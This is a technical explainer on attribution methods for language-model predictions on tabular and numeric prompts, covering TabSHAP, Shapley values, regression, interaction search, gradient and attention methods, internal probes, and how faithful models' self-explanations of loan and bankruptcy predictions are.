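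A lender could avoid all these calls by computing the Shapley values of a conventional model trained on the same data, but those values can differ widely from the language model's. AlMarri, Ravaut and their co-authors compared their language models with LightGBM on the loan data. The direction of a field's effect matched for 60% of the fields, where guessing would give 50%. The rankings of the fields had an average correlation of 0.15, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Chaudhary and colleagues found a higher correlation, about 0.65, between their language model and XGBoost on data about people's incomes. This is probably largely because they had fine-tuned their model on those data, while AlMarri and Ravaut's models were given no examples. Even with a correlation of 0.65, a lender who relied on the conventional model's Shapley values would often pick out the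 wrong fields.

### TabSHAP step by step

Chaudhary and colleagues designed TabSHAP, published in April 2026, for language models that classify rows of data. They tested it on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which they had fine-tuned on each of two datasets, one with 14 fields about income and one with 13 about heart disease. The method has six steps:

1. Write the row as a series of fields such as "age:50", run the prompt and read out the probability of each class, adding up the different spellings of each answer.
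2. Choose the subsets of fields to test. These include every subset that leaves out exactly one field, plus random ones, up to 800 in total.
3. For each subset, delete the missing fields whole, leave the instructions unchanged and read out the class probabilities again.
4. Calculate how similar these probabilities are to those from the complete prompt.
5. For each field, take the average similarity of the subsets that contain it and subtract the average similarity of those that don't.
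6. Subtract the lowest score from every score, then divide by the total so that the scores add up to 1.

The similarity in step 4 comes from the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. If p and q are the probabilities of a class in the complete and the shortened prompt, and m is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ p ln(p / m) + ½ Σ q ln(q / m)

similarity = 1 − JSD / ln 2

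where the sums run over the classes. The similarity is 1 when the probabilities are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. If deleting a field lowers the probability of default from 0.50 to 0.30, the similarity is 0.97. An advantage of this measure is that it works for any number of classes and registers changes that don't flip the predicted class.

However, it doesn't show the direction of the change. Raising the probability from 0.50 to 0.70 also gives a similarity of 0.97. A high TabSHAP score therefore shows that the field mattered, but not whether it counted for or against the applicant. A lender that needs reasons for a rejection would have to find the direction separately, for example by checking whether the probability rises or falls when it removes the field.

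TabSHAP's scores are also not quite Shapley values, as Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge. The Shapley formula gives every subset size the same total weight, so adding a field to an otherwise empty prompt counts as much as adding it to all 1,716 combinations of seven other fields together. TabSHAP weights its sampled subsets equally, and 82% of all subsets of 14 fields contain between five and nine fields. Its scores therefore mostly describe a field's effect when about half of the others are missing, although the decision came from the complete prompt. The 800 sampled subsets are also only about 5% of those possible, so chance differences between the subsets with and without a field add some noise.

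The rescaling in step 6 can mislead readers more than any other step. Suppose three fields have scores of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03 after step 5. Dividing by the total would give 46%, 31% and 23%. TabSHAP first subtracts the lowest score, 0.03, from each, which leaves 0.03, 0.01 and 0, and so reports 75%, 25% and 0%. The least important field always gets zero, even if it had a considerable effect, and the gaps between the others look larger than they are. TabSHAP's rankings are more useful than its percentages, because the rescaling preserves the order of the fields, and Chaudhary and colleagues test that order by deleting the top-ranked fields first and tracking the fall in the model's confidence.

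### Food, energy and an inflation estimate

Exact Shapley values are practical to compute when a prompt contains only a few numbers. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the Bank of England's inflation survey as if it were a member of the public. Each prompt described a person by details such as age, income and housing, then gave recent price rises. For February 2023, these were 17% for food, 9.8% for restaurants and cafes, 88% for energy and 5% for everything else. The model had to choose an answer from a list to say how much prices had risen over the past year. The economists, who work at the Bank, picked this old model because its training data ended in September 2021, before the surge in prices.

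They merged food and restaurants into one component, which left three components and only eight combinations per person. An absent component had a price rise of 0%. For comparison, they also raised each component alone from zero to its actual value, with the other two at their long-run averages. The table gives the average results in percentage points, together with what each component really contributed to inflation, calculated here as its share of household spending times its price rise:

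| | Food and restaurants | Energy | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect when raised alone | 7.04 | 1.74 | 2.10 |
| Shapley value | 6.18 | 2.79 | 1.76 |
| Real contribution | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

Energy's Shapley value is 60% higher than its effect alone. Anesti and colleagues conclude that the model's estimate was especially high because food and energy prices had both risen sharply, which no test of a single component could have shown. The last row of the table shows that food and restaurants moved the model's estimate by more than twice their real contribution, while everything else moved it by less than half of its own. The Shapley values are correct despite this gap, because they describe how the model arrived at its estimate, and the model gave food too much weight, as people also tend to do.

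The study also shows how much the definition of an absent component affects the amount to be divided. When every price rise was set to zero, the model's average answer was 0.07%. When the prompt left out the price information, the average was 3.18%, presumably because the model relied on what it had learned about normal inflation. The full estimate was 10.76%, so the analyst would have 10.7 points to divide in the first case and 7.6 in the second. Anesti and colleagues suggest replacing absent components with their long-run averages when the question is about the effect of *unusual* price rises.

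The three Shapley values in the paper add up to 10.73, but the paper prints their total as 11.73, and it gives the average estimate as 10.76 in one place and 11.80 in another. At least one of these figures must be wrong, though food and restaurants would still come first even if the missing point belonged to another component. Shapley values divide only the part of the estimate above the model's answer when every price rise is zero. That answer is 0.07, which explains the gap between 11.73 and 11.80, although the paper attributes the gap to minor inconsistencies in the model.

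### Regressing the readout on the parts of the prompt

A regression can do a similar job with tools that most analysts already know. The analyst runs many versions of the prompt, records which parts each one contains, and fits a formula such as

readout = β₀ + β₁ × (A is present) + β₂ × (B is present)

where "is present" counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. For the four readouts in the two-field example, the best-fitting coefficients are 0.25 for A and 0.05 for B, the same as the Shapley values. With more fields the two methods can differ. The regression can also include an interaction, a term that applies only when both fields are present:

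readout = 0.20 + 0.30 × A + 0.10 × B − 0.10 × A × B

This version reproduces all four readouts exactly. The −0.10 means the two fields partly duplicate each other. The coefficient of A rises from 0.25 to 0.30 because it now measures A's effect when B is absent. Readers therefore need to know which terms a regression includes before they interpret any coefficient.

Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, tried this with the question "3+2=". They put one of seven instructions, or none, before the question, along with any combination of ten solved sums, five of which had wrong answers. That makes 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts, which they ran on Mistral-7B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For each prompt, they measured the probability of "5" divided by its probability when the prompt contained only the question.

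Without interactions, the regression explained 72% of the variation for Mistral and 76% for gpt-oss-20b. Its coefficients had correlations of 0.969 and 0.997 with a version of the Shapley values, but both were calculated from the same answers, so this agreement doesn't show that either method is right. Wrong sums lowered the probability of "5" in both models. With interactions added, pairs of wrong sums mostly had positive terms, so a second wrong sum usually had a smaller effect than the first.

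A regression can fit well overall and still make large errors on particular prompts. The readout for the question alone is 1 by definition, but the regressions without interactions estimated it at 1.6 for Mistral and 3.3 for gpt-oss-20b. They were fitted mostly to prompts with about half of the solved sums and predicted the almost empty prompt badly. They could also be far off at the other extreme, the complete prompt, which is the one a lender wants to explain.

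Kernel SHAP deals with this by changing the regression so that the formula must match the readouts for the empty and complete prompts, and subsets with very few or very many fields get much more weight. For 21 fields, a subset with one field gets about 92,000 times the weight of a subset with ten. If the analyst includes every subset, the coefficients of this weighted regression are exactly the Shapley values.

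Lauziere and colleagues used prompts made of instructions and solved sums, but the method doesn't require them. With rows of data, it could measure how much of a loan prediction comes from the in-context examples and how much from the applicant's own fields. The main reason for caution is the toy task, since results from two small models adding 3 and 2 may not hold for a prompt with 21 related fields.

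### Fields that act together

A single score per field can't show how fields combine. The either-or model described earlier, in which a high debt ratio or two late payments are enough, has the same Shapley values as two very different rules:

| Rule | Neither | Ratio only | Late payments only | Both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
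| Either is enough | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Both are necessary | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

An applicant with both problems who sorts out the late payments would end up at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the rule. The Shapley values are the same in each case, so they are a poor basis for advice. The missing information is the interaction, which for two fields is

f(both) − f(ratio only) − f(late payments only) + f(neither)

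It is 0 for the first rule in the table, −0.6 when either problem is enough and +0.6 when both are necessary.

An analyst can test every pair of fields in a 21-field application with 232 calls: one with the complete prompt, 21 with one field missing and 210 with two missing. These calls test only interactions between two fields, and only when the rest of the prompt is complete. Larger groups are harder to test because the number of possible groups grows so quickly that methods that test them all become impractical at about 20 inputs.

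*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for interactions among as many as 1,000 inputs. Its standard example is a review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods with one score per word give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although each word is negative by itself. SPEX finds that the pair makes the sentence positive.

The method uses a Fourier transform to rewrite the readout as a sum of terms, one for each possible group of inputs. In the two-field example, the terms are 0.375 (the average readout), 0.125 for A, 0.025 for B and 0.025 for the pair. Each prompt adds or subtracts the last three, depending on which fields it contains. With both fields present, the sum is 0.375 + 0.125 + 0.025 − 0.025 = 0.50. With 100 inputs there are far too many terms to calculate, but Kang and colleagues rely on almost all of them being close to zero. They choose the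 prompts so that the few large terms leave a recognisable pattern in the answers, then recover those terms with the mathematics that phones and disc players use to correct transmission errors. The method replaces absent words with a mask marker, so the results depend on that placeholder.

SPEX predicted the models' outputs for randomly masked prompts up to 20% better than single scores did on film reviews and two sets of reading questions. It fails if many interactions matter at once. It also needs about 20,000 calls to the model for 100 inputs, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a successor by largely the same team. ProxySPEX uses a second regularity: when a group of inputs has a strong interaction, the smaller groups within it usually do too. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns. Butler and colleagues therefore train a set of them to imitate the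 model's answers to masked prompts, then read the interactions from the trees. This takes about a tenth as many calls as SPEX.

ProxySPEX was tested on inputs with 60 or more parts, which is more than most loan applications have. For ten fields, an analyst can run all 1,024 combinations and calculate every interaction exactly. Methods like ProxySPEX become useful for a patient record with a hundred measurements, where a single value may be alarming only in combination with others.

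### When the contributions don't add up

Shapley values add up to the prediction because the intermediate readouts cancel. In the two-field example, f(A) appears once with a plus sign, when A comes first, and once with a minus sign, when B is added to it. If the readout is noisy and the analyst runs the prompt separately each time, the two values of f(A) may differ and so not cancel.

Suppose the prompt with only A returns 0.50 when the analyst calculates A's contribution but 0.40 when the analyst calculates B's. A's Shapley value is still 0.25. B's becomes the average of 0.30 − 0.20 and 0.50 − 0.40, which is 0.10. The two add up to 0.35, although the readout rose by only 0.30. Naudot and colleagues prove that when every comparison uses fresh answers, the Shapley values are not guaranteed to add up to the change in the readout.

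Their remedy is to store the answer for each subset and reuse it whenever that subset comes up. This makes the scores add up to the total exactly, whatever the stored answers are, and it also saves calls. But the scores are still noisy. If the stored answer for A alone is 0.50, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.05. If it happens to be 0.40, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.10. Both pairs add up to 0.30, but the change in one random answer doubles B's score. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored answers can make the model look more consistent than it is.

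Averaging several answers per subset makes the scores more stable, but if the analyst computes each average from new answers for every comparison, the averages still won't cancel exactly. Storing each subset's average and reusing it fixes this. The scores then add up to the average readout for the complete prompt. If that average is 0.50 but the lender acted on a single answer of 0.55, the remaining 0.05 is random variation and isn't attributed to any field.

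A correct total is therefore weak evidence of a correct attribution. When the analyst samples orders and stores the answers, the contributions within each order add up to the full difference, so the total is correct whether the analyst samples one order or a thousand. TabSHAP's scores always add up to 1 because the last step divides them by their sum. To check how reliable the individual scores are, an analyst can repeat the whole calculation with new orders and new answers and see how much each field's score changes.

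## Tracing through tokens, gradients and internal activations

Removing whole fields can take hundreds of runs per applicant and doesn't show what happens inside the network. Other methods score individual tokens, or use the network's weights to follow a number through the layers. Most of these methods need the weights, so they work only with open models.

### Removing one token at a time

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) describes a method that doesn't need access to the model's weights. It runs the full prompt, then the prompt without each token in turn, then a random sample of other subsets. Each time, it measures how similar the model's response is to its response to the full prompt. A token's score is the average similarity for the subsets that contain it minus the average for those that don't. TabSHAP does the same subtraction, but it scores whole fields instead of tokens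 and uses probabilities instead of similarities.

TokenSHAP measures similarity by counting shared words, giving rare words more weight. This suits long answers better than predictions. If the model answers only "Yes" or "No", a fall in the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.55 has no effect on the score. If the model states a probability in a full sentence, most of the words stay the same however much the number changes.

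A number split into several tokens gets a score for each token, and none of these scores is the effect of the whole number, as the "Age: 50" example showed. The method also accepts longer pieces of text, so an analyst can treat each field as one piece. The attribution library Captum allows this for its removal methods, but its gradient methods accept only tokens.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested their method, TokenSHAP, by inserting random words into prompts. On average, it scored the original words 0.033 higher than the inserted ones. The gap was 0.019 when Llama 3 rated the words and 0.017 when the scores were random. Random scores should give a gap close to zero, so part of TokenSHAP's 0.033 may also be due to chance.

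Sampling is a bigger obstacle, because the scores became more accurate than those from removing single tokens only when the sample covered at least 40% of all subsets. For a 20-token prompt, that is about 419,000 runs. The algorithm as printed also caps the number of subsets at the number of tokens, so anyone who followed it literally would remove only one token at a time.

### Gradient times input

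A number in a prompt has no derivative, but the readout does have a slope with respect to every entry of every token's vector. With the weights, software can compute all these slopes in one backward pass through the network. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the entry it belongs to and adds up the results for each token:

score of token t = Σⱼ xₜⱼ × ∂f/∂xₜⱼ

Here f is the readout and xₜⱼ is entry j of the token's vector. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but if the vector for "42" had only two, (0.5, −1.0), and the slopes were 0.2 and 0.3, the score would be 0.5 × 0.2 − 1.0 × 0.3 = −0.20.

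A negative score for "42" doesn't mean that a higher income would lower the risk. The slopes describe the effects of tiny shifts of the token's vector in any direction, and changing "42" to "43" moves it in just one. An analyst can estimate the effect of that change by multiplying the slopes by the difference between the two tokens' vectors, but the estimate is good only if the readout changes at a steady rate between them. When a number is split into several tokens, each token gets its own score.

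Some methods use only the size of the slopes. In the example, this is √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36, which is how strongly the readout reacts to a small shift in the most sensitive direction. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) compute such scores for one answer token, for the whole set of token probabilities or for the model's certainty. They tried the certainty score on Llama-3.2 1B as it continued series of two-digit numbers, where each number was a single token.

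When a series came from a chaotic system with recurring patterns, the model's certainty depended most on earlier stretches that resembled the latest values. Early values had less influence when the series was a random walk. The examples fit the theory that the model finds the closest earlier match and continues from there. But the scores have no sign, so they can't show whether a value made the model more or less certain.

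Slopes can also be close to zero for a number that affects the prediction. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, calls this gradient saturation. For example, the slope of a probability p with respect to its logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0002 at p = 0.9998. Models that reason before answering often give probabilities that extreme, so every token's score shrinks to almost zero. Using the logit as the readout avoids this problem, but slopes can still flatten inside the network.

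### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by measuring the slopes all the way from a reference input to the actual one. The score for one entry of a vector is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where x is the actual input, x′ is the reference and α runs from 0 to 1. A token's score is the sum over its entries. In practice, software averages the slopes at a number of points along the way, which takes roughly 50 to 300 runs according to the Bau Lab notes.

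For example, let f = a × b, with a = 2, b = 3 and a reference of zero for both. At a fraction α of the way from the reference to the input, the slope with respect to a is 3α. This averages 1.5 over the path, so a's integrated gradients score is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope with respect to b is 2α, which averages 1, so b also scores 3. The scores add up to 6, the change in f from the reference to the input. Gradient times input would give a and b a score of 6 each, for a total of 12, twice the actual change.

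As with Shapley values, the result depends on the reference. Common choices are vectors of zeros, the average of all token vectors, the padding token that fills up short texts, and the mask token that stands for a hidden word. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) recommend the mask token because a model's output for the reference should be close to zero. For references of 100 tokens, their model's output was 0.07 with mask tokens and 1.12 with padding tokens. But they tested BERT models, which learn by filling in masked words, and GPT models have no mask token.

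If the reference is another applicant's income, which may seem more natural for a loan, the scores depend on how the tokeniser splits both incomes. Suppose it splits 42000 into "420" and "00" and a reference of 60000 into "600" and "00". The second token is the same in both, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every entry and the token's score is exactly zero. With padding as the reference, the same "00" could get a large score. If a model gives each digit its own token, a reference of 9000 has one token too few to pair with 42000.

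The straight path between the two inputs is also a problem because the vectors that represent numbers don't lie along a line in numerical order. Suppose a model places the digits 0 to 9 evenly around a circle. The point halfway between 2 and 7 is the centre of the circle, which is equally far from all ten digits and represents none of them. The scores still add up to the correct total, as they would for any path, but how the total is divided among them depends on the network's behaviour at points that no prompt can produce.

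Researchers have tried to keep the path closer to real inputs. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) bends the path so that its points lie near actual words. Sinha Roy and Kundu space the points evenly along the straight line, then replace each with a nearby word, adjusted so that each entry moves in only one direction along the path. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) keeps the line straight but moves one word at a time, leaving the rest of the sentence intact.

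Sinha Roy and Kundu masked the highest-scoring 20% of words in film reviews. For one model, this changed the prediction by an average of 0.39 with their method and 0.25 with the straight path. In exchange, their scores no longer added up exactly, with a typical error between 15% and 31% depending on the model and dataset. They tested reviews and reading questions, not numbers. The nearest word to a point between two incomes may not be a number.

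### From token scores to a field's score

A lender needs one score for the debt ratio, not separate scores for "0", "." and "31". Adding up the token scores seems the obvious solution, but the result depends on how the method treats signs. With invented scores, the debt ratio and the income compare as follows:

| | Debt ratio: "0", ".", "31" | Income: "42" |
|---|---|---|
| Token scores | −0.10, 0.02, 0.20 | −0.15 |
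| Sum | 0.12 | −0.15 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Average absolute value | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Income is slightly more important by the sum and by the average, while the debt ratio is more than twice as important by the sum of absolute values. The signed sum can't be computed with methods that return only sizes, such as those in *Jacobian Scopes*. Adding up sizes tends to give higher scores to fields with many tokens, and averaging them can lower the score of a field with a long name. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores to get a score for each sentence.

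With integrated gradients, the plain sum is the only one of the three that preserves the total, but it still depends on the reference. When the reference is padding, the 0.12 measures the effect of having those three tokens in the prompt. If the reference were another applicant's ratio of 0.25, the sum would measure only the effect of the difference between the two ratios.

Analysts also have to decide which tokens belong to a field. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) leaves out punctuation and formatting tokens to reduce noise. This makes sense for ordinary text, but in a number it could remove the decimal point that distinguishes a debt ratio of 0.31 from one of 31.

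### Attention weights

Attention weights seem to offer an attribution without any extra calculation. Each layer has several attention heads, and in each head every token distributes a total weight of 1 over itself and the tokens before it. The head combines information from those tokens in these proportions. The simplest attribution averages the weights the last token gives to each earlier token, over all heads and layers. Adding the averages for all of a number's tokens gives that number's share of the attention.

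This share is never negative, so it can't show whether a field raised or lowered the prediction. It also doesn't measure what information the head took from the token, and a large weight has little effect if that information is unimportant to the answer. After a few layers, the vector at one token also contains information from many others. The vector at the comma after "debt-to-income ratio: 0.31" may by then represent the whole field, so a head that attends to the comma could be using the ratio.

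In 2019 experiments described in the Bau Lab notes, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often correlated little with gradient scores, and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. The notes advise against using raw weights to measure which inputs mattered. The U-shaped pattern that Liu, Yang and Adomavicius found in Llama's attention is therefore only a possible reason for the model's sensitivity to order.

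Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights through the layers to track how information could have travelled from each input token to the last one. According to the notes, its results agree better with the effects of removing tokens than raw attention weights do. But it assumes that layers only mix the tokens' information in fixed proportions, when they also transform it.

### Brackets, separators and a number cut in two

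*Table Understanding and (Multimodal) LLMs* (Borisova, Barth and colleagues, 2025) applied gradient times input to six questions about tables. It compared Mistral-Nemo and Llama-3.2-3B, the best and worst of the open text models it tested. The start and end of the prompt repeatedly received the highest scores, whatever the table contained.

In one example, the models had to fill in gaps in a sentence about a theatre festival. When the table was in Python's dictionary format, which resembles JSON, Llama's scores often fell on brackets, separators and other punctuation. This was less noticeable when the same table was in LaTeX. Llama's answer was wrong in both formats. On another table, Mistral-Nemo's scores looked similar in both formats and put little weight on the LaTeX commands.

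A model may be using the data in its prompt even when brackets get high scores. A bracket marks the end of a row, so the network may collect the row's information in the bracket's vector. If so, adding up only the scores of a field's own tokens would miss part of the field's effect. But high bracket scores could also mean that the punctuation itself influenced the prediction, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two cases.

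Another question asked which of seven datasets had the most genes. The correct dataset had 4,966, but Llama chose one with 918. Its tokeniser had split 4966 into "496" and "6", and Borisova and colleagues suggest that Llama compared 918 with 496 and ignored the last digit. The rest of the table fits this explanation, since the other five datasets had between 1,987 and 3,958 genes, and 918 is the largest number if each is cut to its first three digits.

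But Mistral-Nemo, which splits numbers into single digits, also got the question wrong. The gradient scores can't confirm the explanation either, because they don't show what the network did with the two tokens. Writing the number as "4,966" would be a simple test, since a tokeniser that groups digits in threes would split it at the comma.

All six cases involve finding or comparing entries in a table rather than estimating a risk. They show how a token-level trace can go wrong, but six examples are too few to show how often it does.

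### How networks represent and add numbers

Researchers study the computation itself, which token scores don't describe, by examining the vectors inside the layers, often with probes like the ones that recovered Llama-2's forecasts. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, summarise earlier findings that models represent many quantities, such as dates and geographical coordinates, along particular directions. The further a vector lies in one of these directions, the larger the value. Other studies have found values arranged in circles or in helices, which combine a circle with a direction for size, like a spiral staircase.

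Circles are useful for addition because adding numbers on a circle means adding angles. Place the ten digits 36 degrees apart, so that 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. A network could compute the new angle with the formula

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

The circle doesn't represent how large the sum is, but a direction for size can. To add 28 and 47, a network could work out that the sum is in the seventies and ends in 5. This example is simplified, but Kantamneni and Tegmark argue for the general idea in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), which Takagi and colleagues cite.

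A probe can show that a vector contains information, but not whether the network uses it. Activation patching tests this by copying vectors from one run into another. Suppose the readout is 0.52 with two late payments and 0.45 with one. A researcher runs the prompt with one late payment but replaces the vector at the "1" in layer 5 with the vector at the "2" from the other run. If the readout rises to 0.51, most of the information that affects the prediction is still at that token. If the same swap in layer 20 changes nothing, but swapping the vector at the last token raises the readout, the information has moved there. This works cleanly only if both prompts have the same number of tokens.

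Researchers use attribution graphs to try to map the whole computation for one prompt. They break the model's internal vectors down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and draw arrows to show how each feature affects later ones. In a loan prompt, "late", "payments" and "2" might activate a feature for unreliable borrowers, which then raises the score of "Yes". *Jacobian Scopes* notes that such methods give finer detail than gradients but need much more computation and depend more on the network's design. Researchers also use the name for simpler graphs, such as those in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, which connect tokens to tokens and don't contain internal features.

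### Quantities that share a direction

A loan application contains many numbers about the same person, and a network may not represent them separately. Takagi and colleagues tested this in November 2025 on four open models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 3 and 32 billion. They asked the models questions such as "What is the area of Texas?" and, for each attribute, trained a probe on the internal vector at the end of the question, using 1,000 examples. They then applied each probe to the other attributes of 402 people and 777 places.

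A probe's estimates for its own attribute had an average correlation of 0.73 to 0.82 with the true values, depending on the model. For other attributes, the average strength of the correlation was 0.20 to 0.29. Some correlation between attributes is expected, since people born later also start work later, and larger regions tend to have more inhabitants. But some attributes were more strongly correlated inside the models than in the real data.

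To separate the two explanations, the researchers used partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities are related when a third is held fixed:

r(A, B | C) = (r(A, B) − r(A, C) × r(B, C)) / √((1 − r(A, C)²) × (1 − r(B, C)²))

In Llama 8B, the probe trained on the year someone started work measured their birth year more than their starting year. Its partial correlation with birth year was above 0.4 when starting year was held fixed, but its partial correlation with starting year was below 0.2 when birth year was held fixed. Similarly, the probe for area partly measured population, while the probe for population was much less affected by area.

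A direction labelled "income" could therefore also contain information about debt. If a researcher changed the vectors along that direction and the predicted risk fell, the drop might not come from income alone. Takagi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Heinzerling and Inui in which changing vectors along one attribute's direction also affected other attributes.

Their other experiment tested whether unrelated numbers shift these representations. Before asking for the area of Sapporo, for instance, they showed the model the areas of other places. They used up to eight such examples and asked 1,000 questions about each of six attributes. The more examples they added, the more closely the answers followed the examples' average, even with the true value held fixed. The effect was stronger in the smaller models.

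The internal vectors shifted too. With eight examples, the probe's estimate at the question mark was correlated with the average of the examples. In the Llama models, this correlation peaked in the middle layers. The estimate was more closely related to the examples than to the final answer, and the gap was wider in the larger models, which suggests that later layers can correct some of the shift. Part of the shift may be sensible, because a model that doesn't know a town's area could reasonably guess something close to the other areas in the prompt.

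These results don't transfer directly to a loan prompt, because the models had to recall the areas and birth years from training, whereas an applicant's income is written in the prompt. Large incomes in the in-context examples could plausibly shift the representation of the applicant's own income, but this experiment didn't test that. Takagi and colleagues also found no single set of directions that represents every kind of number, and their method can account for only one confounding attribute at a time.

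### From a sum to a judgement on twenty fields

Addition is much easier to trace than a credit decision. A sum of two numbers has one right answer and a known procedure, so researchers know what to look for inside the network, such as the last digit or a rough total. A credit decision based on twenty fields has 190 pairs of fields that could interact. There is no agreed procedure for combining the fields into a risk, so even a model that predicts well may use a rule that no one would recognise.

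Some findings should still carry over. The network has to represent 0.31 before it can use it in a sum or a loan prediction, and it may compare the ratio with what is normal for borrowers. Takagi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by El-Shangiti and others which found that models use the directions identified by probes when they compare quantities. But results on addition and comparison can't show how the model weighs a late payment against a high income, which depends on what it has learned about borrowers and on the examples in the prompt.

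Nobody seems to have published a full internal trace of a prediction that combines about twenty fields, though one may exist under another name. Research on tables has mostly studied models through their inputs and outputs. Garnelo and Czarnecki conclude from their experiments with Claude that the mechanism behind its poor results on wide tables "remains open". Claude's weights aren't public, so they couldn't have looked for the mechanism inside the network. For an open model, activation patching could at least show where one field's information travels. With a 60-token prompt and a 32-layer network, testing every position at every layer for one changed value takes 1,920 runs.

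## Asking the model which numbers mattered

Tracing a prediction takes much less computation if you ask the model to explain it. Adding a question such as "Which facts mattered most, and why?" also works with closed models and produces an answer in plain language. This answer is a self-explanation, the model's own account of which inputs mattered. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches what actually determined the prediction.

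An unfaithful self-explanation can still sound right. The model generates it token by token, like any other text, and its training data contain many common reasons for refusing loans. A loan officer would write "The two late payments raised the risk" about our applicant, so a model could write it whether or not the late payments affected its probability. To check, researchers compare the explanation with a separate measurement of the model's behaviour, or with preferences they have trained into the model.

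### Labels that don't match the Shapley values

AlMarri and colleagues made the first kind of comparison in December 2025, using Shapley values they had computed for four small open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models predicted whether Polish companies would go bankrupt, whether borrowers would repay their loans and whether finance workers in Hong Kong would fail to renew their licences. The Shapley values covered 250 cases from each dataset. For each numerical field, the researchers correlated the field's values with its Shapley values, counting a correlation above 0.1 as a positive effect, one below −0.1 as negative and anything in between as neutral.

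They then asked each model to label each field as positive, neutral or negative, once without a rationale and once with a short one. The table gives the number of labels that matched the Shapley values, first without and then with a rationale:

| Model | Bankruptcy (20 fields) | Loans (12 fields) | Licences (15 fields) | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10 → 13 | 8 → 8 | 5 → 6 | 50% → 57% |
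| Llama-3.2-3B | 7 → 6 | 5 → 7 | 9 → 8 | 46% → 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 → 4 | 3 → 7 | 4 → 5 | 29% → 37% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3 → 6 | 4 → 3 | 4 → 5 | 25% → 29% |

Random labels would match about a third of the 47 fields, or 16, with a standard deviation of 3. Gemma did clearly better than chance, matching 23 without a rationale and 27 with one. Llama matched 21 both times, and Mistral and Qwen did no better than guessing. Asking for a rationale raised agreement in seven of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in four. Some mismatches involved important fields. In the bankruptcy data, Qwen and Mistral each labeled their most influential field positive, although higher values of it strongly lowered their estimates.

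AlMarri and colleagues conclude that these models can't identify a field's effect on the classification. But they asked the model, "What impact do you think this feature will have on the classification task?" The prompt named the field and the task but didn't show a case or mention the model's own predictions. A model that answered from general knowledge about companies would still have been answering the question. The result therefore shows a mismatch between labels and behaviour more clearly than a failure of introspection.

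The word "positive" is ambiguous here too. In the bankruptcy data the positive class is bankruptcy, so a field such as profit should get the label "negative". A model might choose "positive" because profit is good for a company, or because the field is useful for the task. In the loan data the positive class is repayment, so a field that is good for the borrower usually also raises the estimate. Agreement was highest on the loan data, at 42% without a rationale and 52% with one, compared with 34% and 36% for bankruptcy. The difference is consistent with some models misreading the question, but with so few fields it could be chance.

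Some mismatches may also come from the Shapley values. The researchers estimated them from only four orders, and the correlation they used would make a field count as neutral if both low and high values raised the risk.

A label can also describe borrowers correctly but misdescribe the model's predictions. Across the three datasets, the language models agreed with LightGBM, which was trained on the actual outcomes, on the direction of only 55% to 60% of the fields' effects. If LightGBM's directions are roughly right, a model that described the data correctly would often misdescribe its own predictions. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the labels come from what the models associate with words such as "profit" in the field names. They suggest replacing the names with f1, f2 and so on, but if a question contains only the field's name, the model would then have no basis for an answer.

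### Two fields in a credit-risk study

In an October 2025 study of credit risk, AlMarri and colleagues asked three models a clearer question, whether a field would affect the loan application positively, negatively or not at all. They compared the answers with the models' Shapley values for two fields, the debt-to-income ratio and the sub-grade, which is the lender's own risk rating from A1 (safest) to G5 (riskiest).

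All three models answered that a higher debt ratio counts against repayment. This matched the Shapley values for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, but those for Gemma-2-9B suggested that high ratios raised the estimated chance of repayment. All three answers about sub-grade matched the Shapley values. Five matches out of six is much better than the December results, but it doesn't show that the models had any knowledge of their own workings, because almost anyone could guess that heavy debts and a bad rating count against a borrower.

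Reasonable guesses about other fields can be wrong. A higher interest rate went with a lower predicted chance of repayment in all three language models, but with a *higher* one in LightGBM, perhaps because the sub-grade already accounted for most of the risk. The common-sense explanation that a high rate counts against the applicant would therefore be correct for the language models and wrong for LightGBM. The length of the loan mattered about as much as the interest rate in LightGBM, with an importance score of 0.023, but its score in Qwen was 0.000. If Qwen cited a long repayment period as a reason for a refusal, the reason would sound sensible but probably be false.

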